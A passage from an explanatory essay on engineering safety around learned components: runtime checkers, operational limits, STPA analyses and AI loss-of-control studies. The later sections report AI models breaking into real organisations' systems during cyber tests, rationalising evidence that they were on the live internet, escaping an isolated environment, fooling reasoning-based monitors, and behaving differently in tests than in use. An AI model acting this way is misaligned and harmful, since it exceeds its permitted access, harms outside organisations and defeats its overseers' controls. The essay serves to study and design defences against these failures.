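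The rule has to keep the train inside a *safe region*, the set of states from which the backup can still prevent the hazard. Suppose the emergency brake slows the train by at least 1 metre per second squared, and the motors can speed it up by at most the same amount. One second passes between checks, and the brake takes another second to grip. In the worst case, the train accelerates for two seconds before it starts to slow down. From a speed of v metres per second, the number of metres it needs is

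2v + 2 + (v + 2)^2 / 2

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), that is 40 + 2 + 242 = 284 metres. If the next red signal is further away than this, the checker passes on the network's command. Otherwise it applies the brake until the train has stopped. The proof that this works has three steps:

1. A stationary train can set off only if the signal is more than 4 metres away, which is what the formula gives when v is zero.
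2. While the signal is further away than the formula requires, even the network's worst command leaves enough room to stop from the next check.
3. At the first check where the distance is too short, the brake therefore stops the train before the signal.

This proof doesn't involve the network, so it still holds if the network is retrained. The checker is also small enough to test exhaustively. It takes in a speed up to 200 km/h and a distance up to 5,000 metres, both in whole numbers, and stores whether the brake is already on. That gives about two million cases, which take about two seconds to test at a million tests a second.

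The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement in 2001 under the name Simplex. He meant it for ordinary complex software, but the same idea works for human operators. Many railways have equipment that brakes a train if its driver is going too fast to stop in time. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then rolls it upright and pulls it up at the last moment.

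But the proof depends on how hard the train brakes. If wet leaves halve the braking to 0.5 metres per second squared, the train needs 526 metres to stop from 72 km/h, and a train with only 284 metres left runs 242 metres past the signal. Engineers could use the lower figure in the formula, but the checker would intervene much earlier on dry days too, and trains would have to run further apart.

The checker also needs its own source of information. If it gets the colour of the signal from the same network that drives the train, one misread signal causes both to fail. The checker enforces only one constraint, so a network that brakes hard for no reason can throw standing passengers to the floor without breaking the rule about signals.

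### When stopping isn't safe

A stationary train is usually safe, so a train's backup can be very simple. An aircraft has to land before it can stop. A backup that could land it from anywhere on its route would be nearly as complicated as an ordinary autopilot, and its safe region would be much harder to calculate. The F-16's system performs one manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot, so it needs a pilot.

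An insulin pump has a similar problem. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) includes an analysis of a Canadian program that would set insulin doses for people with diabetes without anyone approving each dose. Its developers train it by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries different actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Too much insulin can kill within hours, but someone who depends on insulin and gets none can become dangerously ill within a day or so.

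A checker for the insulin pump could limit each dose and stop the pump when blood sugar is low. But insulin keeps working for several hours after it is injected, so blood sugar may go on falling after the pump has stopped. The checker would have to record recent doses and predict their effect, which varies with meals, exercise and the patient. Stopping the pump only gains time, and somebody has to use it to help the patient.

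Stopping, even when it is safe for a single machine, can also cause harm if many machines do it at once. Each Waymo car that stopped during the San Francisco power cut may have avoided a collision, but a street full of stationary cars can hold up an ambulance.

### Limiting what the component can do, and where

For the camera in the train's doorway, the safe action is easy, because the door can just stay open, but it is hard to tell when the network is wrong. A checker would have to recognise a hand in a picture, which is the same task the network performs, and a simple program that could do this reliably would make the network unnecessary.

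Engineers can instead restrict the network's *authority*, meaning what its output can make the system do. Suppose the railway keeps the old light beam, and the door closes only if the beam and the camera both report a clear doorway. If the network misses a hand, passengers are no worse off than before the railway added the camera. If it reports an obstruction that isn't there, the door stays open. If that happened at 3 per cent of closings, a train with 300 closings a day would be held up nine times a day. A single delay could be deadly in a burning tunnel, so the driver needs a way to overrule the camera. The railway would lose the beam's protection if it came to trust the camera and stopped cleaning the beam's lens.

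Designers can also limit the conditions in which a learned component operates. They call these conditions its *operational design domain*. A car might drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather, and refuse to do so anywhere else. In an example from the National Academies committee, the car uses satellite positioning to check the road and a camera to check for fog. But the fog detector may itself be a neural network. Suppose there is fog for one hour in 100, the detector misses it one time in 100, and the driving network makes a dangerous mistake once in ten hours of fog. If these figures are independent, the rate of dangerous mistakes in undetected fog is

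10^-2 × 10^-2 × 10^-1 = 10^-5 an hour

Without the detector the rate would be 10^-3 an hour, so the detector reduces it by a factor of 100. But the reduced rate is still 10,000 times what aviation allows for catastrophic failures. As with the train's speed sensors, a different kind of fog sensor would help more than a second camera network.

A car will also meet new things inside its operating limits, and the committee warns that novelty detectors are never perfect either. A network learns only the features that its training task requires. If it learned to tell vans from cars by their shape, it may ignore lights on the roof and treat its first ambulance as an ordinary van. The committee advises caution when the network is unsure. For example, a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down as it approaches, which gives the camera a better view. This depends on the network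 reporting low confidence, so it doesn't help when the network is confident but wrong.

### STPA with a learned component inside

Engineers have to find the hazards before they can design a checker or set limits, and researchers have recently tried using STPA to find them. An analyst can usually explain an unsafe command by studying the controller's rules and its feedback, but a neural network has no rules that an analyst can read.

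In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced that step with experiments. They used reinforcement learning to train a network to fly a simulated delivery drone through a forest. They listed losses, hazards and unsafe commands in the usual way, divided the flight into phases, and then tested how well the drone avoided a tree in different winds. It succeeded every time in still air, 95 per cent of the time at 4.5 metres per second, 55 per cent at 9, and 40 per cent at 18.

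They concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, if the obstacles were like those in its training. Their results don't support this. A success rate of 95 per cent means one failure in 20 flights. The drone flew closer to the tree than their minimum separation of 0.25 metres even in still air, and their analysis lists that as a hazard. Even 20 successes in 20 flights would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above 14 per cent.

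The experiments did show where the training was weak, and the group added stages with stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close. They didn't report whether this helped. Their modified method also finds the causes of unsafe commands by sampling, which brings back the problem STPA was meant to reduce. They acknowledge that their tests may miss rare cases, and that a checker which overrides unsafe actions doesn't work well on behaviour its designers didn't anticipate.

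Rismani and colleagues analysed real projects on paper, but didn't measure whether the results made anything safer. Besides the insulin program, they studied a Dutch system that warns doctors of blood poisoning in premature babies, and programs that turn text into images for film storyboards. They found that most of STPA carried over, but that a component's place in the control structure can change. The warning system only gives advice as long as doctors are free to ignore it. If the hospital requires them to act on every alarm, the program in effect controls the doctors, even though its code is the same.

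The image programs were harder to analyse because people can use them for almost anything. When Rismani and colleagues drew the system's boundary around "use" in general, they couldn't tell which hazards were under anyone's control. They instead drew it around making and publishing one storyboard, where somebody chooses the prompt, a filter screens the picture, and somebody decides whether to release it. This made the analysis possible, but other uses would need separate analysis.

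They also propose a category of accident causes that they call unique to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system does faster than its safeguards change. Such causes existed before AI, though the speed may be new. For example, when doctors began to use pacemakers in children, they went beyond the uses that the original safety analysis had covered.

### Analysing the people around an AI system

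Other researchers treat the AI as the thing that people have to control. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) compiled a table of ways people could lose that control, for analysts to use as prompts. For example, an organisation may depend on an AI system so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off. The system may act faster than its human controllers can respond. Or it may behave well in tests and differently in use, so that the controllers' process model is wrong. The group tried the table on one imaginary AI system, which searches chat messages for bomb threats on behalf of an intelligence agency. They found the table easy to apply, but they can't tell from an imaginary case which factors it leaves out.

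Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed an AI company whose AI agents write and change its own software. An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a task by taking many actions, such as running commands. The group built the company as a composite from public documents, so the findings aren't about any real firm.

In those documents, Carlucci and colleagues found a named person or team who could widen a model's use. They also found a description of the authority to pause or restrict a model, but no indication of who holds it. They note that someone may hold this authority without being named in public documents, but an outsider can't check.

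Their STPA also showed that a command to shut down an agent may come too late, because a warning can wait in a queue or a decision can take too long. They cite a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, during which an agent that acts every five seconds takes 360 actions. They also used a method by Erik Hollnagel, whose work Leveson has criticised, to look for ways that ordinary variation can gradually weaken safeguards. This analysis suggested, for example, that a human reviewer who reads an agent's explanation along with its code may check only that the code matches the explanation.

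These findings are plausible, but nobody has confirmed them inside a company. The group also used a language model to suggest some of the scenarios, and says other analysts would probably have drawn a different control structure.

### The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026

Anthropic disclosed a real case on 30 July 2026, the month after that study. Its Claude models had broken into the computer systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models had to find hidden information on a fictional network. They ran without the safeguards of the released versions so that the tests would measure their full ability. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside firm called Irregular, was connected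 to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

The safety constraint was that a model under test must not be able to act on anything outside the exercise. The controllers, Anthropic and Irregular, had a wrong process model because both believed the environment was sealed. Nobody had checked every route to the internet before the tests began. A month later, Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

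Feedback was missing too. Nobody was monitoring these tests as they ran, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. Six test runs were involved, so if reviewers had looked at one run in 100, they would have had about a 6 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic started looking in July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar event, and found all three within two days. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

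The constraint was also missing from the instructions. Anthropic had told the models, as a fact, that there was no internet access, but had set no limit on where they could search. This resembles the chemical reactor, whose programmers never learned that the water had to flow before the catalyst. Anthropic now advises testers to write such limits as instructions and to check that the test environment is sealed before every test. It has also built a monitor that can block an action, end the test and alert a person.

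In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Anthropic's later assessment is harsher. It includes a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search missed. Anthropic also concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. But it still believes that none of this would have happened if the environment had been isolated as intended.

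An analyst using STAMP can accept both explanations, because the models behaved badly and nothing else enforced the constraint. The difference matters more when choosing a remedy. In a simulated repeat of one incident, the model involved was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent, which is less than a threefold improvement. An environment with no route out would have stopped all three models, as long as its isolation held. All these figures come from the company, which has agreed to an independent investigation by the research organisation METR.

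### Whether anyone can contain a general-purpose system

Supporters of the systems approach say that safety never depended on perfect components. Engineers can't inspect a pilot's brain either, yet airlines fly safely because training, procedures, warnings and other people keep one pilot's mistakes from becoming accidents. Barrett and colleagues add that a chief executive controls an organisation of thousands of people who are collectively far more capable than the executive. They concede that AI may differ in how fast it acts and how widely it can deceive.

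The comparison is strongest for a component with one job. The train's driving network can only set an acceleration, and the checker uses two measurements to determine whether to intervene. Doubters reply that a general-purpose system has no such short list of possible actions. An agent that can type commands of up to 100 characters has about 10^198 possible commands, and commands that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination. A company can allow only certain commands without approval and cut off internet access. Each restriction makes the agent safer but less useful, so there will be pressure to relax it.

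A large network's process model is also hard to inspect. An engineer can check the door controller's memory to see whether it records the train as moving, but nobody can read a large network's picture of its situation in the same way. Anthropic withdrew some of its July claims about what its models had believed because it had relied on what the models wrote about their own reasoning. The other methods it then used, including measurements inside the networks, gave only weak evidence.

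Simple checkers are also scarce. A program can easily check whether an agent has contacted an outside computer, but not whether 1,000 lines of new code contain a deliberate weakness. Companies therefore use other AI models as checkers, which again raises the question of whether the two fail independently. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its incidents, those that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the most serious one because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. The company says the monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. A checker should therefore judge what the component does and give little weight to the component's explanation.

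A general-purpose system may also find flaws in whatever contains it. The network that drives a train cannot look for weaknesses in the emergency brake. Anthropic contrasts this network with OpenAI's models, which got out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The chance that a barrier fails can then depend on how capable the system behind it is, so testing the barrier with an earlier model gives little evidence that it will contain the next one.

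The doubters have the better argument about general-purpose systems as a whole. System design can still prevent particular losses, such as an agent reaching a hospital's computers, when the barrier is physical or simple enough to verify. It does much less to prevent harm from the outputs people want, such as a subtle error in medical advice. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their approach can work for AI far more capable than today's. They suggest that if no effective control structure is possible, trying to draw one may at least show designers that they shouldn't build the system.

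### What standards require

For road vehicles and aircraft, the standards assume a component with a defined job. None requires proof that a network is always right.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, builds on ISO 21448 and on the car industry's older standard for malfunctions. Developers who follow it derive requirements for the AI component from the hazards of the whole vehicle, show that their data suit those requirements, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring after release. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, according to the National Academies committee.

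UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane, is closer to the designs described above. The car must detect when it is reaching its operating limits and prompt the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop. The rule applies whether or not the system contains a neural network.

Aviation has moved more slowly. DO-178C requires developers to trace code back to requirements, and nobody can do this for the individual weights of a neural network. Under EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning, developers instead define an operating domain, control the training data and provide evidence that the network works on new data. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not those that keep learning in flight. For unmanned aircraft, the standard ASTM F3269 describes how to add a monitor and a backup to a function too complex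 to certify in the usual way.

General-purpose AI has no comparable standard, according to Carlucci and colleagues. California law and the EU's code of practice require developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of losing control of them, but Carlucci and colleagues object that neither defines this risk precisely enough for regulators to apply it consistently.
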